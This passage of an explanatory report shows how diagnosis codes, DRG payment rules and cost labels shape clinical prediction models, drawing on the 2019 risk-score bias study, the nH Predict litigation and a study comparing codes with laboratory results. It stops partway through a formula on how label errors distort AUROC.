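# How billing codes and diagnostic groupings shape what clinical AI learns and reports

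## How an illness becomes a billing record

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying in hospital, or that drafts text for clinicians. Much of it is trained on records that hospitals and insurers keep for billing and payment. These records represent an illness as a diagnosis code, a short string of letters and digits from an official list. The hospital sends the codes to the insurer in a claim, which is a request for payment. The codes then stay in large, cheap databases, where they are easy to count. To find out which of a million patients had pneumonia, a developer can search for a few dozen codes in seconds, while reading the charts would take years.

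The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began in 1893 as a list of causes of death, so that countries could compare their mortality statistics. The World Health Organization took it over in 1948 and expanded it to include illnesses that people survive. In 1983 Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, began paying hospitals by category of stay, based largely on ICD codes. Diagnoses have affected what American hospitals are paid ever since. Other countries also tie payment to codes, but the link is most direct in the United States, where most of the research comes from.

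### From symptoms to codes

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after three days of fever, cough and breathlessness. A chest X-ray shows a patch of inflamed lung. Her white cell count is high, and her blood sodium is 128 milliequivalents per liter. CCO's *Electrolyte and Acid/Base Disorders*, a guide for coders, sets the threshold for hyponatremia (low blood sodium) at 135. The physician admits her, writes "community-acquired pneumonia" in the note, starts antibiotics and limits her fluids. She goes home four days later.

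Up to this point the record consists of measurements and prose. After discharge, a professional coder, usually on the hospital's staff or under contract to it, reads the chart and turns it into codes. In a doctor's office, the clinician often picks the codes from a menu. Coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). ICD-10-CM is the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. The two agencies, the hospitals' trade association and the professional association for health records staff all approve the guidelines, and federal law makes them binding.

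The coder first chooses a principal diagnosis, the condition found, after study, to be the main reason for the admission. Here that is pneumonia. The physician never named a bacterium, so the coder uses J18.9, pneumonia with the organism unspecified. CMS and NCHS give pneumonia of unknown type as an example of a proper "unspecified" code, and they forbid coders to pick a more specific code than the chart supports. Coders leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a disease they have already coded, so the fever and cough do not appear in the billing record.

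The low sodium has a code, E87.1, but the coder cannot assign it from the lab value in the chart alone. Codes must be based on what the patient's "provider" has documented, the provider being the physician or other practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis. The guidelines allow a few exceptions for details that other staff usually record, such as a nurse's staging of a pressure ulcer or a dietitian's note of body mass index, but the diagnosis itself must still come from the provider. If the physician wrote "hyponatremia, restrict fluids", the coder adds E87.1 as a secondary diagnosis. If the physician wrote "Na 128, recheck tomorrow", the coder can leave the code out or send the physician a query, a written request to clarify the chart.

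"The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient" for coding, CMS and NCHS write, and coders do not test that statement against clinical criteria. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia from a faint shadow on an X-ray can therefore produce the same code as one who requires a clear X-ray finding and a positive culture. Hospital coders also treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as established, though outpatient coders are not allowed to. For some pairs of conditions that the classification joins with the word "with", coders must assume that one caused the other unless the chart clearly indicates otherwise, so a claim can include a causal link that no clinician recorded.

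### From codes to a payment

Medicare pays for most hospital stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that is computed from the codes and sets a largely fixed payment. The current version, Medicare Severity DRGs (MS-DRGs), dates from fiscal 2008 (which began in October 2007), according to the *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff. A program called a grouper assigns the DRG from the principal diagnosis, the secondary diagnoses, the procedures, and sometimes the patient's sex and discharge destination. According to Find-A-Code's *DRG Grouper 2019*, a vendor's tutorial, the grouper usually first uses the principal diagnosis to place the stay in one of several broad categories, most of them organ systems. It then checks for an operation and searches the surgical groups if it finds one, or the medical groups if it doesn't.

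The woman with pneumonia falls in the respiratory category and had no operation. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), the official logic for fiscal 2027, divides "simple pneumonia and pleurisy" into three groups. Her group depends on her secondary diagnoses, some of which CMS classes as a complication or comorbidity (CC) and some as a major one (MCC). The stay is DRG 193 if she has at least one MCC, DRG 194 if she has a CC but no MCC, and DRG 195 if she has neither.

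CMS lists low sodium as a CC for fiscal 2026, and it is not among the 2027 deletions in Norwood's *CC/MCC changes in 2027 IPPS final rule*, a consultancy's digest. One word in the physician's note therefore moves this stay from DRG 195 to DRG 194, even though the blood results, drugs and four days in bed are the same. If the physician had also diagnosed severe malnutrition, which CMS lists as an MCC, the stay would have gone to DRG 193. A second CC would have changed nothing, since one is enough. To limit double counting, the CMS manual explains, each CC or MCC has a set of principal diagnoses that cancel it, and the set for low sodium has only 17 codes.

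Each DRG has a relative weight, which reflects the "estimated relative cost of hospital resources", in the phrase that ACDIS's *Q&A*, from an association of documentation specialists, takes from the payment rule. Before adjustments for local wages and the like, the sum is short:

payment = (operating base rate + capital base rate) × relative weight

Heart failure splits into the same three tiers as pneumonia, and its weights show roughly how much the tiers differ. The weights below are the federal ones for fiscal 2026, as the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services reproduces them for its own hospital payments. The base rates for that year, $6,752.61 and $524.15, come from IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary.

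| Secondary diagnoses | Pneumonia group | Heart failure group | Heart failure weight | Heart failure payment before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one MCC | 193 | 291 | 1.2838 | $9,342 |
| At least one CC, no MCC | 194 | 292 | 0.8490 | $6,178 |
| Neither | 195 | 293 | 0.5660 | $4,119 |

A single CC raises the heart failure payment by half, or about $2,060. The August rule raised the base rates for fiscal 2027 to $6,848.98 and $540.03, so each tenth of a point of weight now adds about $739. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) lists a correction from late September, which may have changed the last digits. The hospital gets more for an unusually expensive patient only when its costs exceed the normal payment by a large margin, $49,346 this year according to IHA.

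The tiers reflect the higher cost of treating sicker patients. A flat price for every pneumonia would penalize the hospitals that take them. Ballad Health's *Johnson City Medical Center MS DRG Metrics* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026, a typical pneumonia stay at that hospital lasted 2.86 days and cost $6,278 with a CC, and lasted 4.14 days and cost $9,605 with an MCC. Still, what counts as a complication is a decision about payment, and CMS revises it every year, so a code's status can change even when patients are no easier to treat. Norwood notes, for example, that the codes for homelessness and inadequate housing lost their CC status on October 1, 2026.

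CMS also recalculates the weights each year from hospitals' cost reports and past claims. According to IHA, the 2027 weights are based on stays that ended between October 2024 and September 2025. The codes hospitals recorded for those stays therefore help set Medicare's 2027 payments.

### Other codes in the same record

Several other code systems describe the same four days, and studies of clinical AI draw on all of them. Each system serves a different purpose, so it matters which one a study used.

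ICD-10-CM, the list of diagnoses, has 74,879 codes in fiscal 2027, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. A separate American list, ICD-10-PCS, covers procedures on hospital inpatients and has 79,258 codes, according to CMS's *2027 errata icd 10 ms drgs version 44*. The grouper uses codes from both lists to sort every stay into one of 768 DRGs, the current number in HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*. A researcher who has only the DRG can tell that the woman had pneumonia and some complication, but not whether the complication was low sodium.

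Her physicians bill separately from the hospital. Their claims use Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list of codes owned by the American Medical Association. CPT includes codes for tests and operations, as well as visit-level codes that grade how demanding an encounter was, with five levels for emergency visits. A visit-level code therefore describes the clinician's work and only indirectly the patient's state.

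Hierarchical condition categories (HCCs) are groups of diagnosis codes used to adjust what Medicare pays private plans, to which many Medicare patients belong. Medicare pays these plans a monthly sum for each member. Under risk adjustment, the sum is higher for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher spending, and each HCC raises a member's risk score by a set amount. HCCs accumulate over a year of visits, whereas a DRG describes one hospital stay. The same diagnosis can count in one scheme and not in the other. Low sodium, for example, lifts a hospital stay into a higher DRG but belongs to no HCC, as *Hypo-osmolality and hyponatremia* on the code-lookup site HCC Buddy shows.

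Clinical vocabularies are the exception because they exist to record care. The best known is SNOMED CT, an international list of medical concepts with defined links between them, such as the link from a type of pneumonia to the lungs. When a clinician adds a problem to a patient's electronic record, the software often stores it as a SNOMED CT concept and suggests a matching ICD code for the bill. Payment does not depend directly on the concept, and large claims databases usually do not contain it.

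### How a prediction model learns from the record

A developer who wants to predict pneumonia assembles past patients and gives the computer two things about each. The inputs are what the model may look at, for example age, temperature, blood results and earlier diagnosis codes. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, here 1 if the stay has a pneumonia code and 0 if it does not. From the inputs the model computes a probability *p*. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to make an objective as small as possible. For a yes-or-no label *y* the usual objective is the average over all patients of

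−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

When the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The developer then tests the finished model on patients it has not seen. However detailed the inputs are, *y* is the only outcome in the training objective, and usually the only outcome in the test. If coders missed a patient's pneumonia, training pushes the model to miss it too, and the miss counts as correct in the test.

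Papers in this literature often report four measures of accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the pneumonia code. The model flags 150 patients, and 80 of those have the code.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves alone: 830 of 900, or 92%.
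- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 of 150, or 53%. It falls when the outcome is rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 10 coded cases among the 1,000 patients, about 9% of alarms would be correct.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so a model that doubled everyone's risk would keep its AUROC.

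Researchers apply the first three measures to codes as well as models. For example, the sensitivity of a pneumonia code is the share of patients with pneumonia whose records contain the code.

### Condition, recognition and code

All these figures depend on how "the outcome" is defined. With coded data, it could mean that the patient has a condition, that a clinician recognizes it, or that a code for it appears in the record. These often agree, but not always. Low sodium goes unrecognized if nobody orders a blood test, and a physician may recognize and treat it without writing down a diagnosis that the coder can use. A code can also appear without the condition, as when a "probable" pneumonia is coded but turns out a week later to have been heart failure.

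To see how this affects the accuracy figures, suppose experts reread all 1,000 charts from the example. They confirm the 100 coded cases of pneumonia and find 50 that were never coded, 30 of them among the patients the model flagged. Measured against the experts' diagnoses instead of the codes, positive predictive value rises from 53% to 73%, because 110 of the 150 flagged patients had pneumonia. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 73%, because the model flagged 110 of the 150 patients who had it. The model has not changed, and nobody could have predicted from the original test whether either figure would rise or fall.

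Missing codes do limited harm if they are missing evenly. Leave false codes aside and write *s* for the chance that a patient who has the condition ends up with the code. Then

P(code) = *s* × P(condition)

A model trained on codes underestimates risk but still ranks patients correctly if *s* is the same for everyone. If *s* differs between groups, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, if one hospital codes 80% of its pneumonia cases and another codes 40%, a patient at the first with a 25% chance of pneumonia has a 20% chance of getting the code, while a patient at the second with a 40% chance of pneumonia has a 16% chance. A model that predicts the chance of the code perfectly, and can tell the hospitals apart, will rank the first patient as higher risk even though the second is more likely to have pneumonia.

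## Predicting cost instead of need

A model can misidentify who is ill when hospitals code the same illness at different rates. Spending data raise a similar problem, because the amount an insurer pays on a claim depends on how much care the patient received as well as on how sick the patient was. Many developers have nonetheless trained models to predict spending in order to find the patients who most need help. They use cost as a proxy for need, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one.

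The best-documented example is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Companies rarely let outsiders examine such products, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had the score's inputs and outputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the same patients' later health records. This allowed them to trace an error to its cause.

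### The program and its score

High-risk care management gives patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets it. Health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates from the time of the study.

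The researchers studied a large academic hospital's primary care patients who were in risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. These contracts generally make a health system share the financial risk of its patients' care. The researchers compared the 6,079 patients who identified as Black with the 43,539 who identified as White and as no other race or ethnicity. Commercial insurance covered 71% of the patients, and Medicare covered the rest. Counting each patient once per year gave about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them from Black patients.

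The software used a year of each patient's claims data, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. It produced a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who received extra information from the patients' records and considered whether to enroll them. The manufacturer had trained the software to predict total medical spending, but the hospital treated the score as a measure of need.

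### Equal scores, unequal health

If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally sick. The researchers tested this by counting the active chronic conditions in each patient's record. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8.

Diagnosis codes feed into that count, so it could reflect coding habits as well as illness. But blood tests and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on a coder, also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. They had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers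 calculated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

The researchers ran a simulation to show how the gap affected places on the program. They compared White patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and swapped them wherever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

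The second figure, the study's best-known number, measures how large the gap was. The simulation only replaced White patients with Black ones, and it used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance. No model the researchers trained came close to a 46.5% share.

The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was calibrated in both groups, meaning that its predictions matched average outcomes. An audit that checked the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

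The score could predict cost accurately but health poorly because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more active conditions, an average of 1.90 against 1.20. Dividing cost by the number of conditions gives a crude estimate of about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

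Black patients also received a different mix of care, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a randomized trial in Oakland in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Their own data do not show how much each cause contributes.

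### Why accurate cost predictions misrank need

The mechanism fits in one line. Write *N* for a patient's need, in arbitrary units, and *a* for the dollars of care the patient receives per unit of need. Then

cost = *a* × *N*

Suppose two patients each have 10 units of need. The first receives $800 of care per unit and the second receives $1,000, so they cost $8,000 and $10,000. A program enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000. If a model predicts both costs perfectly, the program will enroll only the second patient.

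At a cost threshold *T*, a patient qualifies once need reaches *T*/*a*. That is 11.25 units for the first group and 9 for the second, so patients in the first group have to be 25% sicker to qualify. These numbers are invented, but the gap is close to the 26.3% that the researchers measured at the hospital's threshold. Someone in the first group with a need of 11 costs $8,800 and misses the cutoff, while a less sick person in the second group, with a need of 9.5, costs $9,500 and qualifies.

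A larger dataset does not correct this bias. As the number of training records grows, the predictions of a model trained on cost approach the true average cost of patients with the same inputs. Extra records remove random error around that average, but they do not change *a*, because every new patient in the first group also received $800 per unit. The first patient's prediction therefore gets closer to $8,000. Obermeyer and colleagues write that, under these conditions, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

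Extra inputs can even make the ranking worse. If the model has only the two patients' diagnoses, which are identical, it predicts the average cost, $9,000, for both, and both get in. If it also has last year's spending, its predictions improve to $8,000 for the first patient and $10,000 for the second, and the first patient loses the place. Leaving out race does not prevent this. The commercial score matched actual costs in both groups without race as an input, so the other inputs must already have accounted for most of the difference in spending.

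Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general version. Let *c* be the cost prediction that uses the extra input, and measure need on the same scale as cost. Their theorem is equivalent to the following statement about average squared error in predicting need:

change in error = average of [Var(*c*) − 2 Cov(*c*, need)]

The variance and covariance are calculated among patients who have the same values for all the other inputs. Var(*c*) measures how far the extra input spreads their predictions apart, and it can only add error. The covariance is positive if patients with higher predictions also have greater need. The extra input improves predictions of need only if the covariance exceeds half the variance. In the example, the variance is 1,000² and the covariance is zero, because both patients have the same need,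 so the extra input makes predictions of need worse. If cost differed from need only by random noise, more inputs would generally help.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried this on synthetic patient data that the 2019 researchers had released, which imitate the hospital's records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used 128, all describing current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and enrolled more Black patients, regardless of the program's size. A developer who can only train on cost can therefore limit the damage by dropping past spending from the inputs. The label is still wrong, however, and Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later handbook in which Obermeyer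 and others warn that a model with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the label. They trained three models on two thirds of their data, using the same methods and without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost, defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

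| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also raised the group's share of all active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%. The group accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but for almost as much avoidable cost as the group chosen by the cost model, even though the new label contained no prices.

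The choice of label changed the racial makeup of the group by more than 12 percentage points, but it changed standard accuracy measures by only a few. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so the choice is easy to treat as a technicality.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is better evidence than the hospital study alone because it covers a national population and comes from a company with no interest in finding the fault. It also shows that the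 manufacturer could remove most of the disparity while keeping cost as part of the label.

Doctors corrected little of the error, if any, even though the hospital asked them to review everyone who scored above the 55th percentile. Only 1.3% of patient-years led to enrollment, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

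### When cost is the right target

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for all the care they pay for, and in a single unit, so a developer can add the cost of a hip operation to that of a year of insulin and compare the total with any other patient's. A simple count of conditions, by contrast, gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure. Cost was also the industry standard. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

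For budgeting, cost is the outcome to predict. An insurer forecasting next year's spending needs the $8,000 figure for the first patient in the example, even if the rate of $800 per unit is unfair. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who want to find expensive patients to reduce total spending from developers who use cost as a stand-in for future need. The 2019 result is a problem for the second group. It also matters for budgeting when funding for a group of patients is based on the forecast, because past undertreatment then lowers future funding.

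Care management is a harder case because saving money is one of its aims. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict total cost reasonable because the program could save the most on patients with the highest future costs. The evidence they cite does not support that assumption very well. Care management mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and home health. A patient due for expensive planned surgery will have a high total cost, but regular calls from a nurse are unlikely to change it. Avoidable cost is a more sensible label if the aim is savings, and the model trained on total cost captured 18.7% of it, compared with 21.5% for the model trained to predict avoidable cost.

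Need is also an imperfect target because the sickest patients may not be the ones the program helps most. Someone with eight advanced illnesses may gain less from a care manager than someone with three that are still controllable. The program is meant for the patients who will benefit most, and identifying them requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without it. Health systems skip this step by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. The study compared labels and did not measure who benefited.

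The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, drawn largely from diagnosis codes. Replacing cost with this count replaces differences in *a* with differences in *s*, the chance in the earlier formula that a condition gets its code. That is an improvement if doctors diagnose the two groups more evenly than insurers spend on them. The laboratory results suggest that the health label at least showed the disparity in the right direction, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have few diagnoses as well as low costs. Missing diagnoses could therefore hide some of the remaining disparity.

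### Later work and the deployed score

The basic finding holds beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that care management models inherited racial bias from a nationally representative US survey. Simple statistical corrections reduced the bias significantly.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to the synthetic data, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, and looked for groups of patients for whom the prediction was wrong. The overall averages nearly matched, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the patient-years, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in four healthier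 groups. The sickest 3% of patients had 7.7 conditions on average, while the converted score predicted 4.3.

This qualifies the original account by showing that the racial gap has two sources. The cost-based score understated the illness of the sickest patients of both races, and Black patients were more often among them, with 49% of Black patient-years in the hypertension group against 33% of White ones. Within that group, the score also understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Part of the harm therefore arises because cost understates chronic illness in patients of both races, and a correction aimed only at race would miss that part.

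Modenesi and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their label. Training on illness instead of cost reduced the Black–White gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap the 2019 study did not examine. This would happen if women received more spending per recorded condition. The model trained on illness had no such gap, and the commercial score had a small one of 0.11.

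The program itself also changes what patients cost. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) classified patients as high or low on both cost and chronic conditions, then counted how often cost put a patient in the wrong category. The error rates differed substantially between patients in the program and those outside it, so a developer who corrects for the average error will overcorrect for some patients and undercorrect for others. The paper concludes that the main results from 2019 probably stand, because Obermeyer and colleagues had checked whether the program's effects differed by race.

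Researchers have also tried to make the choice of label less dependent on judgment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares how well candidate labels can be learned for different groups. It can only choose among labels that have already been collected. Its developers report that a sample of only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions.

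Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Modenesi and colleagues and the 2023 analysis all used the same synthetic dataset, so a peculiarity of one hospital, or of the process that generated the data, could affect all three. The manufacturer's national replication and the survey data are the main safeguards against that.

It is unclear how much the product has changed. In 2019 the researchers described an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and a plan to put better labels into a future version, but they gave no release date. The 84% reduction came from an experiment. The later analyses of the score, including the one from November 2026, use data derived from the 2013–2015 records, so they are evidence about what happens when a model predicts cost, not about which label the product uses now.

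### Predicting days of care: the nH Predict case

Insurers also rely on predictions of how much care a patient will use. After a hospital stay, many older people move to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, developed a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long that care should last. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes that the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others.

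Days of care, like dollars, are an imperfect measure of need. Some past patients left a facility because they had recovered, others because their coverage ended or their families could not pay. If a patient needed 30 days and the insurer stopped paying after 20, the record may well show 20. A model could predict such stays very accurately and still recommend too little care. To find out whether nH Predict does this, researchers would need to compare its predictions with independent measures of how patients fared, as the 2019 study did.

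Most public claims about the tool come from a lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs were members of Medicare's private plans (Medicare Advantage). *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm AGG, quotes the complaint's allegation that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse care. Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm calculated that his rehabilitation was complete, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

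The complaint is also the source of the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That win rate is a reason to examine the denials, but it does not measure how often the algorithm was wrong. If the insurer issued 10,000 denials and both percentages applied to them, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. Even if all 20 appeals were decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are common across Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests denied in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

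Potter, relying on reporting by the health news site STAT, writes that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the prediction worked much like a limit, whatever the patient's doctor thought. The court has not confirmed these claims.

In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth to continue, Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge threw out several state law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and later confirmed that the remaining claims concern only the terms of the insurance plans. Those terms matter because the plan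 materials stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that UnitedHealth broke this promise, without proving that the algorithm's estimates were inaccurate.

UnitedHealth has opposed handing over its records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the plaintiffs' request for them on March 9, 2026 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). It granted all or part of six of the seven categories requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These include internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, though the order does not establish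 what any of the documents will show.

In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce them. It also moved the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, when a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The latest dispute is over UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. In August the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argued that the company had missed the deadline for adding this defense by more than a year. The case was still in progress when Potter reviewed it in late September.

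## Billing codes as the definition of disease

Developers often use diagnosis codes to decide which patients had a disease. They treat patients as having kidney injury, for example, if one of a few codes appears on the hospital stay, and as not having it otherwise. A diagnosis code names an illness, unlike cost, but a model trained on it still predicts who will get the code. How well the model identifies the disease therefore depends on how common coding errors are and which patients they affect.

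### Codes compared with laboratory results

These errors are hard to measure for most diseases, because the codes are often the only convenient record of who was ill. Low blood sodium is an exception, because a laboratory result defines it. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Stanford Medicine in California checked the codes on about 244,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022 for seven such conditions: acute kidney injury, high potassium, low blood sugar, low sodium, anemia, and shortages of platelets and of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They compared the codes for each condition with four laboratory definitions, which were any result outside the hospital's normal range and results beyond set thresholds for mild, moderate and severe disease.

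On average, the codes had a sensitivity of 0.203 and a specificity of 0.984. About one in five admissions with the abnormal result had a matching code, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 admissions without it. An abnormal result can go uncoded even when the clinician noticed it. A sodium level that is one point low and normal again the next morning may not merit a diagnosis, and American coders cannot assign a code from a laboratory value alone.

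The two children's hospitals also coded very differently. Their patients were similar in age, sex, length of stay and mortality, yet the odds of a code were higher at Stanford for all seven conditions, from 2.2 times as high for low neutrophils to 18.4 times as high for high potassium. If 1% of Toronto admissions had the potassium code, for example, about 16% of Stanford admissions would have it. Laboratory results differed much less, though some of those differences were also statistically significant. Diagnosis codes affect payment more directly in the United States than in Canada, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers did not test this. Differences between the two record systems could also have contributed.

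Coding also varied within each hospital. At Stanford, children's wards with more abnormal results generally had more codes (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.87, depending on the condition). In Toronto, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.36, so the number of codes on a ward was a poor measure of how many of its patients had the condition. A model that uses the ward as an input could learn these differences in coding as differences in risk.

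### How label errors change predictions and accuracy

The formula given earlier for the chance of a code left out false codes. Write *f* for the chance that a patient without the condition gets the code anyway, which is 1 minus the specificity. With *s* as before, the sensitivity of the code,

P(code) = *s* × P(condition) + *f* × [1 − P(condition)]

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, then at the average rates from Toronto and Stanford, about 20 of those 100 get the code, and so do about 14 of the other 900. The coded prevalence is therefore about 3.5% instead of 10%, and about 59% of the patients with the code have the condition.

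When a condition is rarer, the coded prevalence can be correct even though most of the coded patients don't have the condition. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have it and the error rates are the same, about 4 of them get the code, along with 16 of the others. The coded prevalence then matches the true prevalence of 2%, but only one in five of the coded patients has the condition.

A model that predicts these codes perfectly will assign a 20% risk to a patient who certainly has the condition. A prediction of 10% corresponds to a 45% chance of having the condition. If *s* and *f* are known and the same for everyone, a developer can convert the predicted risk into the chance of having the condition, and the model ranks patients correctly even without this conversion.

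The errors also distort the test. Suppose they occur at random among patients with the condition and among patients without it. Write *q*₁ for the share of coded patients who have the condition, and *q*₀ for the share of uncoded patients who have it. Then

AUROC against codes = 0.5 + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (AUROC against the condition − 0.5)

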